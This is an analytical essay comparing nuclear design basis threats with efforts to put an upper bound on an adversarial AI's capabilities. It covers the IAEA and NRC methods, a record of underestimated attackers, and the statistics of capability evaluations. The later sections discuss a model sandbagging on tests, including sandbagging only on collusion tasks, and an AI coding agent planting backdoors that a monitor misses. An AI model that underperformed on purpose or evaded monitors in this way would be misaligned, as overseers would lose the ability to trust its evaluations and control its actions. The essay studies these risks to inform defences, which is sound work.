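# Why the capabilities of an adversarial AI are harder to bound than those of human attackers

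## What is a design basis threat, and how does it set a limit on the attacker?

A design basis threat is the official description of the attackers that a high-security site must be able to defeat. It covers their numbers, skills, weapons and tools, and any help they have from inside. Governments use these descriptions mainly for nuclear power plants and stores of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. Engineers use the description to plan fences, sensors and guard posts, and testers then check the finished defences by playing attackers who match it. Without a design basis threat, nobody could tell when a site had enough protection, because someone could always imagine a stronger attacker.

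The description therefore limits the capabilities that the attacker is assumed to have, at least for design purposes. Whether anyone can set a similar limit for an AI system that works against the people who run it depends a good deal on how the limit for human attackers is set. That limit is based partly on evidence about real groups and partly on decisions about how much protection a society wants to pay for and who should provide it.

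The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear technology, set out the usual method in its 2021 guidance, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (Nuclear Security Series No. 10-G). The guidance does not bind States, though many follow it. A design basis threat is one kind of threat specification, a written description of an attacker that designers use to plan defences. The operator receives the description and has to show that the site's defences would beat the attackers in it. The IAEA also describes a looser kind, the representative threat statement, which a regulator uses to draw up a fixed list of security measures without showing the operator the threat information.

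That takes more effort on both sides, so the IAEA recommends a design basis threat chiefly for the most dangerous nuclear material and for plants where sabotage could cause a serious release of radiation. It also suggests that States consider one for lesser sites in some cases, including when they are uncertain about the attacker, for example because a highly capable group has unknown intentions or the data are too limited to trust.

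### From intelligence reports to a written attacker

A design basis threat begins with a national threat assessment. Officials gather what intelligence services, police, customs, the armed forces and Interpol know about potential attackers, along with operators' incident reports, records of past attacks and open sources. They also use attacks on other critical infrastructure as analogues. The IAEA advises analysts not to rely on any single source and to weigh each source's trustworthiness and technical expertise. For each threat they identify, analysts assess about twenty attributes, including motivation, persistence, group size (counting support staff), money, planning skill, computer skill and knowledge of the site. The IAEA acknowledges that data may not exist for all of them.

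Officials then screen the groups. They identify the targets where a malicious act could have consequences that the State considers unacceptable, and ask whether each group could cause those consequences. They can drop a group that lacks the ability, or one that has neither motive nor intention, although the IAEA urges caution about dropping a highly capable group merely because it seems to have no motive. Analysts must ignore a site's existing defences when they judge ability, because an operator might later remove those defences if the description no longer included anyone for them to stop. Officials also record why they excluded a group, and review the decision if relevant new information emerges.

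Analysts then sort the surviving groups into types, such as terrorists or criminals, and compile the attributes of each type. They adjust the result for policy and cost and tailor it to the site's location, design, operating practices and any local threat. For a shipment, they consider the route and mode of transport. Other authorities and affected parties comment, and a single authority settles the final text.

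The operator uses this description to write attack scenarios. Each scenario includes a path into the site, an estimate of how long the barriers will delay the attackers, and the probability that sensors will detect them. These estimates depend on the attackers described. Six people with power tools get through a door faster than two with hand tools, so guards who would arrive in time to stop the two may arrive too late to stop the six.

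### What goes into the blank table

The guide's appendix is a blank template for a design basis threat, with one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed attackers. The authority fills in each cell with a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a short menu. The table below gives the main rows, and its last column matches each one to sources of evidence. The IAEA lists these sources elsewhere without matching them to the rows, so the matches are inferences, though they are fairly easy to make for human groups.

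| Row in the model table | What the authority enters | Evidence that could fill it for a human group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | A number | Size of the parties in past attacks; police and intelligence reports |
| Level of funding | Low or high | Intelligence and police work on sources of money |
| Insider support | Active or passive; violent or non-violent | Operators' incident reports; past insider cases |
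| Planning skills | Ability to plan a diversion, attack in several groups at once, or blend physical and cyber attack; knowledge of the layout | Reconstructions of earlier attacks |
| Willingness to kill; willingness to die | Yes or no for each | The group's record and its declared aims |
| Weapons and explosives | Types of weapon; type and quantity of explosive | Seizures by police and customs; use in past attacks |
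| Cyber expertise | Social engineering (tricking staff), use of commercial tools, development of new tools, knowledge of office or process-control systems | Reports from computer security organisations and commercial firms |
| Influence on the supply chain | Yes or no | Known cases of tampering before delivery |
| Persistence | Long-term or repeated attacking capability | History of the group's campaigns |

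Nearly all this evidence concerns groups that already exist and have left traces. It also depends on facts about people that are too familiar to be written down. The number of attackers is informative because trained people have roughly the same abilities, can carry about the same amount, and can each be in only one place at a time.

Officials have also reasoned that the need for secrecy limits the number of attackers. In the 1990s the American design basis threat was a team of three attackers with one passive insider, someone who would supply information but take no part in the assault. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it had not changed much since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few members. The assumed number of attackers therefore rested partly on an argument about how human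 plots are discovered. The United States revised the design basis threat after the attacks of September 2001.

### Why the attacker is not the worst of everything

In paragraph 6.16, the IAEA advises that the attributes in the table should form a credible combination, one that a single adversary could realistically have. It advises against simply combining the largest number of attackers, the most funding and the best computer skills found anywhere in the assessment.

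Suppose an assessment covers a militia that can send forty riflemen but has no computer skills, and three hackers who have never held a weapon. If officials combine the most dangerous features of each, they get forty riflemen who can also take over the plant's control systems. Such a group may not exist, in which case a site that prepared for it would be wasting money. The operator's scenarios still have to cover collusion between insiders and outsiders, and attacks that are partly physical and partly cyber, so they can include an alliance, but only if someone argues that it is plausible.

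Sandia National Laboratories, which does this kind of work for the US Department of Energy, described a similar approach in a set of slides, *Development Process to Identify Potential Design Basis Threat* (2015). Analysts first filter the material by its relevance to the targets and by whether any data on capability exist. They then compare the capabilities of the groups and build a composite attacker that represents the bulk of the data, explicitly "not worse case". Because of the second filter, a group about which nobody has data is left out of the composite, however capable it may be, unless someone adds it back later.

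The credibility rule works because analysts have long experience of which attributes go together in people. They know, for example, that large groups are hard to hide and that military skill takes years to acquire. Without such experience of an attacker, an analyst could fear a combination of attributes that is impossible, or rule out one that would be absurd in a human group but is ordinary for that attacker.

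### How policy moves the ceiling

Even a perfect threat assessment would not determine the limit on the attacker's assumed capability, because officials adjust the collated attributes for policy. According to the IAEA, conservatism tends to raise the limit, because officials want to allow for uncertain data and keep the defences effective as the threat changes. Cost can lower it. Officials weigh the site's benefits to society against the harm of a successful attack and the cost of making one less likely, and they compare this with the cost of protecting explosives, chemicals or biological agents that could do similar damage. They also consider the confidence of the public and of neighbouring States. For a new plant, a State may assume a more capable attacker than current evidence supports, since upgrading a working plant can be expensive.

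One adjustment, in paragraph 6.18, allows officials to include attributes of threats on which they have little or no current intelligence, as a matter of prudence. This is especially important for attackers without a track record. Thin intelligence on hostile AI systems therefore does not by itself prevent officials from writing a design basis threat for an AI.

The method gives officials little guidance on how to choose the figure. The IAEA points them to analogues, to credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated, and to their own judgement of how attributes might change. An official with no data at all would have to turn these into a number with little further help, and the result would arguably be a policy choice presented as an estimate.

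### Who faces an attacker above the limit

A national assessment is likely to identify some attackers whom no plant operator has the resources to stop. In paragraphs 6.27 and 6.28, the IAEA has the State set a threshold of capability to deal with this. The operator has prime responsibility for protection and response against attackers below the threshold, and the State is responsible for those above it, though the operator may help to protect the site or limit the consequences. The design basis threat describes only attackers below the threshold.

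A design basis threat therefore limits what the operator must defend against. It is not an upper bound on attackers' abilities, because the State that issues it does not claim that no attacker exceeds it, and some may well do so. The arrangement depends on the State's ability to deal with those attackers in time. For human attackers this is usually a reasonable assumption, since few armed groups can outfight an army. Anyone who applies the method to AI has to say who, if anyone, would fill the army's role in dealing with attackers beyond the operator's limit.

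The description also has to be reviewed regularly. In paragraph 8.3 the IAEA gives 12 to 18 months as an example interval, and each review follows the same process as the original assessment. A review should come sooner after an attack anywhere that changes the perceived threat, a change in the law, the introduction of a new type of facility, or a request from an operator. If attackers have an unexpected capability that demands immediate action, officials can warn operators and respond before the full reassessment is complete. The IAEA suggests that States prepare for this by defining a series of alert levels, each with its own extra measures. The scheme therefore allows for the threat to change between reviews, but it assumes that somebody will notice the change.

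### The American rule as an example

US federal regulations have included design basis threats since 1979. They appear in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) administers. In its FAQ, the NRC calls them a general description of potential adversaries against whom a licensee must defend "with high assurance". One covers radiological sabotage, and the other covers the theft or diversion of nuclear material in quantities that matter for weapons.

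The wording in force in July 2026 is in *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. It resembles the IAEA's table with some entries left incomplete. It describes attackers who are dedicated, have military training and are willing to kill or be killed. They know enough to find the equipment that matters. They may come as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several, or as separate individuals. They have automatic weapons with silencers, incapacitating agents, explosives, and vehicles for land and water. A knowledgeable insider may pass them information, disable alarms or join the fighting. A vehicle bomb may arrive by land or water, possibly in coordination with the assault. The last item is "a cyber attack", with no description of the attacker's skills, tools or persistence.

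The number of attackers is missing too. Sandia's slides suggest that this is because officials prepare a broad description for the published regulations and a separate one, with the specific characteristics, for people who need to know. The NRC also keeps most of its threat analysis out of public view. Withholding the number is sensible because attackers would want to know it, but it means outsiders can't check the part of the limit that most affects how many guards a site needs.

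The NRC's *Threat Assessment* describes how the agency keeps the design basis threat current. Staff follow terrorist tactics and a range of intelligence, write a review of the threat environment every 12 months, and notify the Commission at once if significant information casts doubt on the threat descriptions. The agency calls the sabotage threat "a reasonable hypothetical threat", which fits because it is a composite that matches no actual group. The agency has also rewritten the text when needed. After issuing orders to licensees on 29 April 2003, it added similar requirements to the general regulations through the final rule in its *Design Basis Threat*.

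Policy is easiest to see in what this revision left out. It covers attack by land, by water and over the internet, but not from the air, as World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* pointed out. Nobody after September 2001 could have estimated that terrorists were unable to use aircraft. The natural reading is that the regulator declined to make air attack the plant owner's problem. (The IAEA, for its part, tells States to consider attacks from a distance with drones or missiles.)

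People still disagree about who should respond to an attack. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed dropping the minimum of ten armed responders at a power reactor. Each licensee would determine how many it needs to defend against the design basis threat of sabotage. It could rely partly on police or other armed responders from offsite, or entirely on them with the Commission's advance approval. The NRC (2026) described the change as a move from prescriptive rules to performance standards, and its chairman argued that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies.

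Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, objected in the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that local police have competing duties and lack the training and resources to stop modern terrorists. His objection bears on the IAEA's division of labour. If the police become the plant's own response force, the operator depends on public forces for attackers below the threshold as well as above it, and the written description doesn't show this change.

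### Terms for an AI attacker

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote. Training produces the *weights*, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Each running copy is an *instance*, and many instances can run at once from the same weights.

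By itself, a model only turns inputs into outputs, usually text. For longer tasks, developers put it in a *scaffold*, or harness, which is software that gives the model memory, a procedure to follow, and tools such as a web browser or command line. An *agent* is a model that uses a scaffold to pursue a task over many steps, choosing its actions as it goes.

*Capability* means what a system can do if it tries, as distinct from what it tends to do. The IAEA similarly distinguishes an attacker's capabilities from motivation and intent. An *adversarial AI* is an AI system that pursues aims that conflict with those of the people who run it. The cause might be a flaw in training or tampering by an outsider, and the defences have to work in both cases.

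Such a system would be hard to place in the IAEA's table. It most resembles an insider, because its operators have given it access to their own computers, but the IAEA defines insiders as individuals with authorised access, by which it means people. The row for numbers would presumably give a count of instances. Expertise would depend on both the model and the scaffold, so that entry could go out of date if somebody improved the scaffold without changing the weights.

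The evidence would also come largely from *capability evaluations*, tests in which researchers set a model tasks to find out what it can do, rather than from police files and seized weapons. Nothing on the IAEA's list of sources is quite like this, since no intelligence service can test a terrorist group repeatedly at will. But researchers also have to consider that a model might do badly on purpose, which they call sandbagging.

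## How well have such limits held against human attackers?

The American record does not justify assuming that human attackers are well understood and that only AI poses a problem. Since the late 1970s, officials have underestimated attackers, used cost to decide how strong an attacker to plan for, and run sites that could not stop even a weak one. Only the underestimates show that human ability is hard to bound. The other failures were in policy or guarding, and could have happened even if officials had known exactly what the attackers could do.

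### Why officials can estimate what a human group can do

An armed group has to recruit people, train them, buy equipment and communicate. Each step takes time and can expose the plan to informers, border guards and wiretaps. Attackers are also physically limited, since even the best soldiers are not many times stronger or faster than ordinary ones. Groups also tend to copy methods that have worked for others, so past attacks are a reasonable guide to future ones.

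The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) how the NRC used facts like these when it revised its design basis threat after September 2001. The NRC's threat staff chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells worldwide. They rejected a larger number because a larger cell would be more likely to be caught before it could attack in the United States. They based the size of the vehicle bomb on earlier bombings. The largest in the United States, at Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT. They also limited the weight of equipment each attacker would carry, since people who carry too much move slowly.

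For weapons and tactics, the staff used a screening method they had begun to develop in 1999. They first dropped anything that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining item, they asked which groups had used it, how often, against what kind of target, and whether it was for sale on the open or black market. They gave less weight to weapons seen only in civil wars, where groups can operate more openly. The evidence included police finds of one weapon in caches inside the United States, although nobody had used it there, and captured terrorist training videos that showed another.

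Even so, the staff had little intelligence specific to nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from attacks on other targets, mostly in other countries. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting the NRC's number of attackers, but they stressed how uncertain it was. Extrapolating from other attacks is reasonable with human attackers, because people have much the same physical limits everywhere.

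The capabilities of insiders are harder to estimate, because an employee who acts alone doesn't need to recruit anyone and may not need to buy anything. The NRC's commissioners partly relied on background checks, drug tests, psychological evaluations and annual reviews by supervisors to make a hostile insider less likely. These measures may well work, but officials can learn little from them about how much damage a hostile insider could do.

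### How far September 2001 exceeded the estimate

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons sites, writes its own design basis threat. The version in force in September 2001 dated from 1999 and used the same number of attackers as a 1998 assessment by the intelligence agencies. The number is secret, but GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) called it relatively small. The September 11 attacks pointed to larger groups, larger vehicle bombs and a greater desire for mass casualties than the 1999 version assumed, and department officials soon realised that it was obsolete. This is the clearest case of an estimate that was too low, because the department had not reduced the intelligence agencies' number.

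The size of the error depends on how one counts the attackers. The nineteen September 11 hijackers were about six times as many as the three outside attackers that civil nuclear plants had to plan for in the 1990s. But they split into four teams of four or five, each only slightly larger than three. The NRC's staff leaned towards counting by team, concluding that several such cells would not necessarily attack the same plant.

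The hijackers had taken flying lessons and carried small blades, neither of which would have astonished an analyst in 1999. The department's description even acknowledged attacks from the air, but it did not specify them or require protection against them. Planners seem to have missed the combination of flight training, coordination and willingness to die, rather than any one skill. Even for human attackers, the IAEA's credibility rule is therefore only as good as analysts' sense of what is credible.

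None of this tested the defences of a nuclear site. According to the 9/11 Commission, the original plan for the September 2001 attacks included nuclear plants, but the hijackers attacked other places. Nuclear sites face so few serious attacks that their safety record is little evidence of whether the assumed number of attackers was right. Officials mostly learn that an estimate was too low when other kinds of targets are attacked.

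### How cost and policy lowered the limit

The NRC's April 2003 revision shows how hard it can be to separate an estimate of attackers' capabilities from a decision about money. In January 2003 its staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state authorities. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the inclusion of a violent insider. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first, and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It also argued that some plants lacked the land to keep a bomb of that size at a safe distance.

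The staff then reduced the bomb to the size that NEI had proposed and removed a number of the weapons, but kept the violent insider. They said that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the original one, and also cited practical concerns. NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis and not from the industry's objections. GAO did not disprove this, but found that the process created the appearance of industry influence. The NRC had the same people analyse intelligence and collect the industry's comments at the same time, which it said was to speed up the work after September 2001.

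The commissioners made further cuts, removing two weapons that their staff had judged an attacker could plausibly use and reducing the weight each attacker could carry. One commissioner considered the weapons characteristic of an "enemy of the United States", and the regulations do not require plants to defend against such enemies. That exemption dates from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. Another accepted that attackers had become more likely to use these weapons, but wanted the staff to find out whether a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against them.

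Commissioners can legitimately decide what private guards should have to do, but GAO objected that they had no written criteria for doing so. The NRC replied that detailed criteria could unduly restrict its judgement. According to GAO's follow-up, the agency later moved the collection of comments to a different branch from the one that assesses threats. But readers of the finished description still can't tell whether a weapon is missing because attackers are unlikely to have it or because it would be expensive to stop, which also makes it hard to judge how good the underlying estimates were.

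The Department of Energy had a similar internal argument. Its May 2003 description raised the number of attackers, but at most sites it remained well below the intelligence agencies' new estimate. Only sites and operations that handled complete nuclear weapons had to plan for a force near the bottom of the estimated range. Other sites with weapons-grade material planned for roughly the same number as in the early 1980s. Some officials called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford.

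The department's security office defended the lower number. It said that the intelligence agencies had described the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, whereas the department was planning for the next five years in the United States, where terrorists find it harder to operate. This argument about capability may have been partly right, but GAO pointed out that the intelligence agencies had stopped distinguishing between attacks at home and abroad after September 2001. The department's own study of earlier descriptions had found that budgets and politics seemed to have influenced the numbers in them.

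The number then rose and fell again within a few years. Because the figures are secret, the best public indication comes from the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigned for stronger protection. Its *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) compared the assumed forces with the nineteen hijackers. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2005) confirms that the 2004 design basis threat was much more demanding than its predecessor and explains the change. The reporter George Lobsenz described the policy that replaced the design basis threat in 2008.

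| Version | Assumed attackers | What led to the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A relatively small group, the same size as in the 1998 intelligence estimate | A new intelligence estimate |
| May 2003 | More than in 1999; fewer than half of nineteen, according to POGO | The attacks of September 2001 |
| October 2004 | Close to nineteen, according to POGO | Criticism from GAO and Congress, and a new review of intelligence |
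| November 2005 | Weaker than in 2004, according to POGO | The cost of meeting the 2004 version, according to POGO |
| 2008 | A "graded" policy in place of the design basis threat | Apparently a wish to be able to lower requirements at some sites if officials judged the threat less severe, according to Lobsenz |

The threat the department planned for grew much stronger in 2004 and then weaker in 2005, though terrorists themselves did not. If POGO's account is right, most of that change reflected what the department was willing to pay for. The five sites run by its energy and science offices had estimated that meeting the 2004 version might cost them another $384 million to $584 million over several years.

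### When the guards could not stop a weaker attacker

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three people broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where the United States processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. The site had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) notes that the intruders were antiwar activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun. They cut through three fences, reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on its wall with a hammer.

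*Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2012) found failures at almost every step. A camera covering the spot where the activists entered had been out of order for about six months. An officer pointed another camera at the area but did not notice the activists in the picture. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive told investigators he did not notice the activists until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

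A better estimate of the attackers' abilities would not have helped, since any plausible description would have included people far more dangerous than these three. Budget pressure may have contributed, because the guard contractor had cut patrols after being told to plan for less money. If so, the cuts weakened the defences without changing the assumed strength of the attacker.

Like Y-12, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had defences that fell short of its own standard. The department was about to remove the laboratory's most dangerous material, so it allowed the laboratory to plan for the weaker attackers in the 2003 description. When inspectors staged mock attacks in April 2008, the guards did badly even against those attackers and received the lowest possible rating. Yet in September 2007 the local federal office had rated the laboratory's security performance 100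 percent satisfactory, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2009).

Tests could also be too easy. During a mock attack at a civil nuclear plant, GAO saw a lapse that may have let guards learn about the scenario beforehand. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that when inspectors returned to Y-12 after the break-in, one of them found a copy of the next day's guard test in a patrol vehicle. Even if guards had no advance knowledge, the NRC's standard exercises limited the mock attackers to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. Beating them showed that a plant could defend against that threat, but not whether the threat had been defined strongly enough. Around 2006 the NRC approved harder exercises, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly beaten the first two mock attacks.

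### How much time officials had to correct their mistakes

Between the late 1970s and 2006, the NRC revised its design basis threat for power plants only twice. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center was bombed and someone drove a vehicle into a nuclear plant site, both in 1993. The other revision followed the attacks of September 2001. Both times, officials reacted to something that had already happened, which is an unreliable way to keep an estimate current.

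The revisions were also slow. The intelligence agencies finished their new assessment in January 2003, nine months late, and the Department of Energy took 21 months to issue a new description. Department sites had added guards and searched more vehicles within hours of the attacks, but they officially continued to plan for the attackers described in 1999. Sites did not have to be fully ready for the larger force in the 2004 version until October 2008, seven years after the attacks.

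Delays like these leave sites exposed, but a fence or guard post designed for the attackers of 2001 was still useful when builders finished it several years later, because attackers had changed little. An attacker in 2008 could carry about as much as one in 2001, took about as long to train, and had to hide from the same kinds of police work. One of the weapons that NEI wanted to exclude had been a staple of terrorist groups since the 1970s. Drones and cyber attacks probably change faster than truck bombs do, so future descriptions of human attackers may not stay accurate for as long.

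The American record suggests that officials can misjudge human attackers' capabilities several-fold and may find out only after a disaster. But attackers usually change slowly enough that correcting the estimate is still worthwhile. The same institutions could cope with an AI whose abilities changed at that pace, or with a faster-changing one if they learned to revise their descriptions of the attacker and rebuild their defences in months rather than years.

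## What would have to be shown to put an upper bound on an AI's abilities?

An upper bound is a claim that an attacker's abilities do not exceed a stated level. For an AI system, most of the evidence comes from tests, which are much better at showing what the system can do than what it can't.

### Why a failed test shows less than a successful one

A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, or it may even have failed on purpose. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. No principled method exists for telling whether *elicitation*, the work of bringing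 out a model's best performance, has succeeded. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model might let it pass a test it had failed.

A model might also acquire a missing skill during the attack. Through in-context learning, models can learn from the material they are reading without any change to their weights. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task could look safe and still learn enough this way to succeed.

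Even a success on a test is only a rough guide to what a model could do in a real attack. A model that answers 60 percent of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but it might do considerably better in a real attack, which isn't drawn from that set. Designers know that they have to defend against at least the abilities they have seen, but they don't know how much more ability to plan for.

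Researchers can occasionally prove that a model can't do something without testing it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model, which can't process audio because of how its developers built and trained it. A similar proof is hard to imagine for hacking or persuasion, because a model can do both entirely through text.

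### From a test result to a limit on risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Joshua Clymer, sets out what a convincing upper bound would require. (Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their aims.) Clymer defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on the score of particular models, in a particular setting, on one measure of harm. He divides the procedure into four steps.

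Suppose a software company worries that its AI coding agent will plant backdoors, hidden flaws that would let someone into its systems later. The company first chooses a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors planted per month. It then designs a proxy task, which resembles the real work but is safe to run. For example, it might give the model programming problems and tell it to plant a backdoor that a monitoring program won't notice. Next, a *red team*, people who play the attacker, gets the model to attack as well as it can, a step called elicitation. Finally, the company extrapolates from the results to estimate how many backdoors to expect in its real code.

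The proxy task can be very different from the harm it stands in for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that testers can't find out whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. They can check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Somebody then has to judge what the result implies about building the weapon, and the exam's statistics don't help with that judgment.

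### Standing in for a person or for the model itself

Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation, which use similar techniques for different purposes. *Human-bounding elicitation* covers what a person could do by improving the model, for instance by training it further or giving it a better scaffold. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* covers the possibility that the model will, without human help, behave more dangerously in real use than in testing. In both cases, testers replace something they don't trust with a substitute at least as dangerous, which he calls a bounding adversary. Defences that hold against the substitute should also hold against the original.

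For human adversaries, testers mostly have to compare their own labour and skill with the attackers'. A red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. If outside researchers publish a better scaffold, both the terrorists and the red team can use it. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, although they think current tests fall well short of what it requires. They also doubt that testers could match a state, whose abilities are secret, or stay ahead of anyone once the weights had leaked.

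An adversarial AI is a harder case because no human has to find its abilities before it can use them. The substitute has to perform as well in the test as the AI itself would in an attack. Barnett and Thiergart think a misaligned system might be far better at using its abilities than testers are at eliciting them. Clymer is less categorical and regards the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question. The two views still overlap, because his upper bound depends on a list of assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart doubt anyone can establish.

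Clymer also restricts this analysis to *stationary* deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Without this restriction, the red team would have to stand in for everyone who might improve the model, including the whole machine-learning research community. He suggests dividing a changing deployment into short periods, treating each one as fixed, and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. This resembles the IAEA's regular review of the design basis threat. The approach works only while the model stays on secure servers, because a developer who discovers a dangerous new ability must be able to respond. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so some change will always happen between tests.

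### When can training bring out a hidden ability?

One substitute for an untrusted model is a *helpful-only* version of it, which its developer has trained to follow instructions even when they are harmful. To show that this version performs at its best, Clymer proposes that the developer list the reasons it might not. It might still be averse to causing harm, it might answer as a person would even when it could give a better answer, or it might be sandbagging.

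An aversion to harm would probably affect many tasks, so the helpful-only training would tend to remove it. Sandbagging is harder to remove, because a model could confine it to the few tests that matter most. The developer would need separate evidence that the model is not sandbagging, such as scores that follow the trend set by earlier models, or good results on easy problems and bad results on hard ones, as expected. This evidence is weak for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as a model's ability to fool a tool that inspects its internal workings.

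Testers can instead divide the dangerous tasks into a training set and a test set, train the model on the first and measure it on the second. To treat the result as an upper bound, they have to show that a model that underperforms on the test set would also underperform on the training set, that the training penalises underperformance, and that the penalty is enough to remove it.

Clymer gives an example of how this can fail with only ten dangerous tasks, five used for training and five for testing. One task, which tests whether the model will collude with other AI systems, happens to fall in the test set. A model that sandbags only on collusion would try hard throughout training and then deliberately fail the collusion test. With thousands of similar tasks, some collusion tasks would almost certainly end up in the training set, but testers rarely have that many.

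A human grader also can't penalise a model for withholding a strategy that the grader has never thought of. Training the model to copy human demonstrations may not help either, because models can work in ways that people don't. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so an agent trained to imitate the experts might have done worse. People can partly compensate by spending a week on work that took the model five minutes, but this becomes less effective as models get further ahead of them.

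Developers may be unable to use training to reveal some of a model's abilities. A model that learned to learn over several days might also be able to learn over a month, even though its developers don't know how to train it on tasks that long. They would then have no way to force it to show that ability. Researchers can check their methods by hiding a known ability in a model and trying to recover it, but this provides no evidence about abilities that nobody has seen yet.

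An estimate of a model's abilities doesn't have to be exact if there is a large enough margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, which few people would expect to cause a catastrophe. The margin has to be large because it is difficult to rule out that later advances in scaffolding could make an AI system dangerous. The margin also shrinks as models improve. An AI able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that the tests were meant to rule out.

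### What a hundred failures show

Extrapolating from test results requires statistics. Suppose the company's red team runs 100 trials and the model never gets a working backdoor past the monitor. The best single estimate of its success rate is zero, but a model with a small, nonzero success rate could also fail all 100 times by chance.

If each trial is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. This chance is below 5 percent when *p* is above about 0.03, so the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is about 3 percent. After *n* failures in a row the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons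 who claimed to have had no deaths or complications.

A limit of 3 percent may not be very reassuring. If the agent submits 2,000 changes a month and tries to plant a backdoor in each one, the limit allows for 60 successes. With a 3 percent chance each time, it would have a better than even chance of at least one success after 23 attempts. The agent can keep trying if its failed backdoors look like ordinary bugs, but it effectively gets one try if the monitor catches the first failure and the company shuts it down.

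Lower limits take many more trials. To get the limit down to 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a success, which is expensive if each trial is a long task. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the question as a formal test of whether the true success rate is below a chosen safety threshold. They found that several widely cited reports of missing abilities had too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. Too few trials can miss a real ability, since a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of failing 100 trials in a row.

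Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also suggest checking results as they come in and stopping when the evidence is strong enough, which takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. Testing several abilities takes more trials, because each one is another chance to miss something. With ten abilities and 100 failures on each, a standard correction raises the limit for each ability from about 3 percent to about 5 percent.

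The rule of three leaves out what the testers knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including that knowledge, and argues that deliberately cautious limits can backfire in later calculations. Including it makes sense for an operation that many surgeons have performed. For a new AI model, the obvious prior knowledge is the record of earlier, mostly weaker models, and using it could make the estimate too low just when a model has improved sharply.

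Testers can also learn more from each trial than whether the model passed or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even when the answer they got was harmless. They then extrapolated how the highest of these probabilities would rise with many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts, which concerned instructions for making dangerous substances, were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

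Forecasting from a small test is useful because a deployed model may answer billions of prompts, while a typical test has hundreds or thousands. But a forecast is not an upper bound. When Jones and colleagues predicted how dangerous the worst prompt in a larger set would be, their estimate was too low about a third of the time. They also assumed that the test prompts and the real prompts came from the same source, and that attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. An adversarial AI might well choose when to attack, so its attacks would not be a random sample of anything the testers had seen.

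### The assumptions behind the figure

The 3 percent figure is valid only under four conditions that the formula can't be used to check: the trials represent real use, the model doesn't deliberately underperform, the testers use the best available method, and the system stays the same afterwards.

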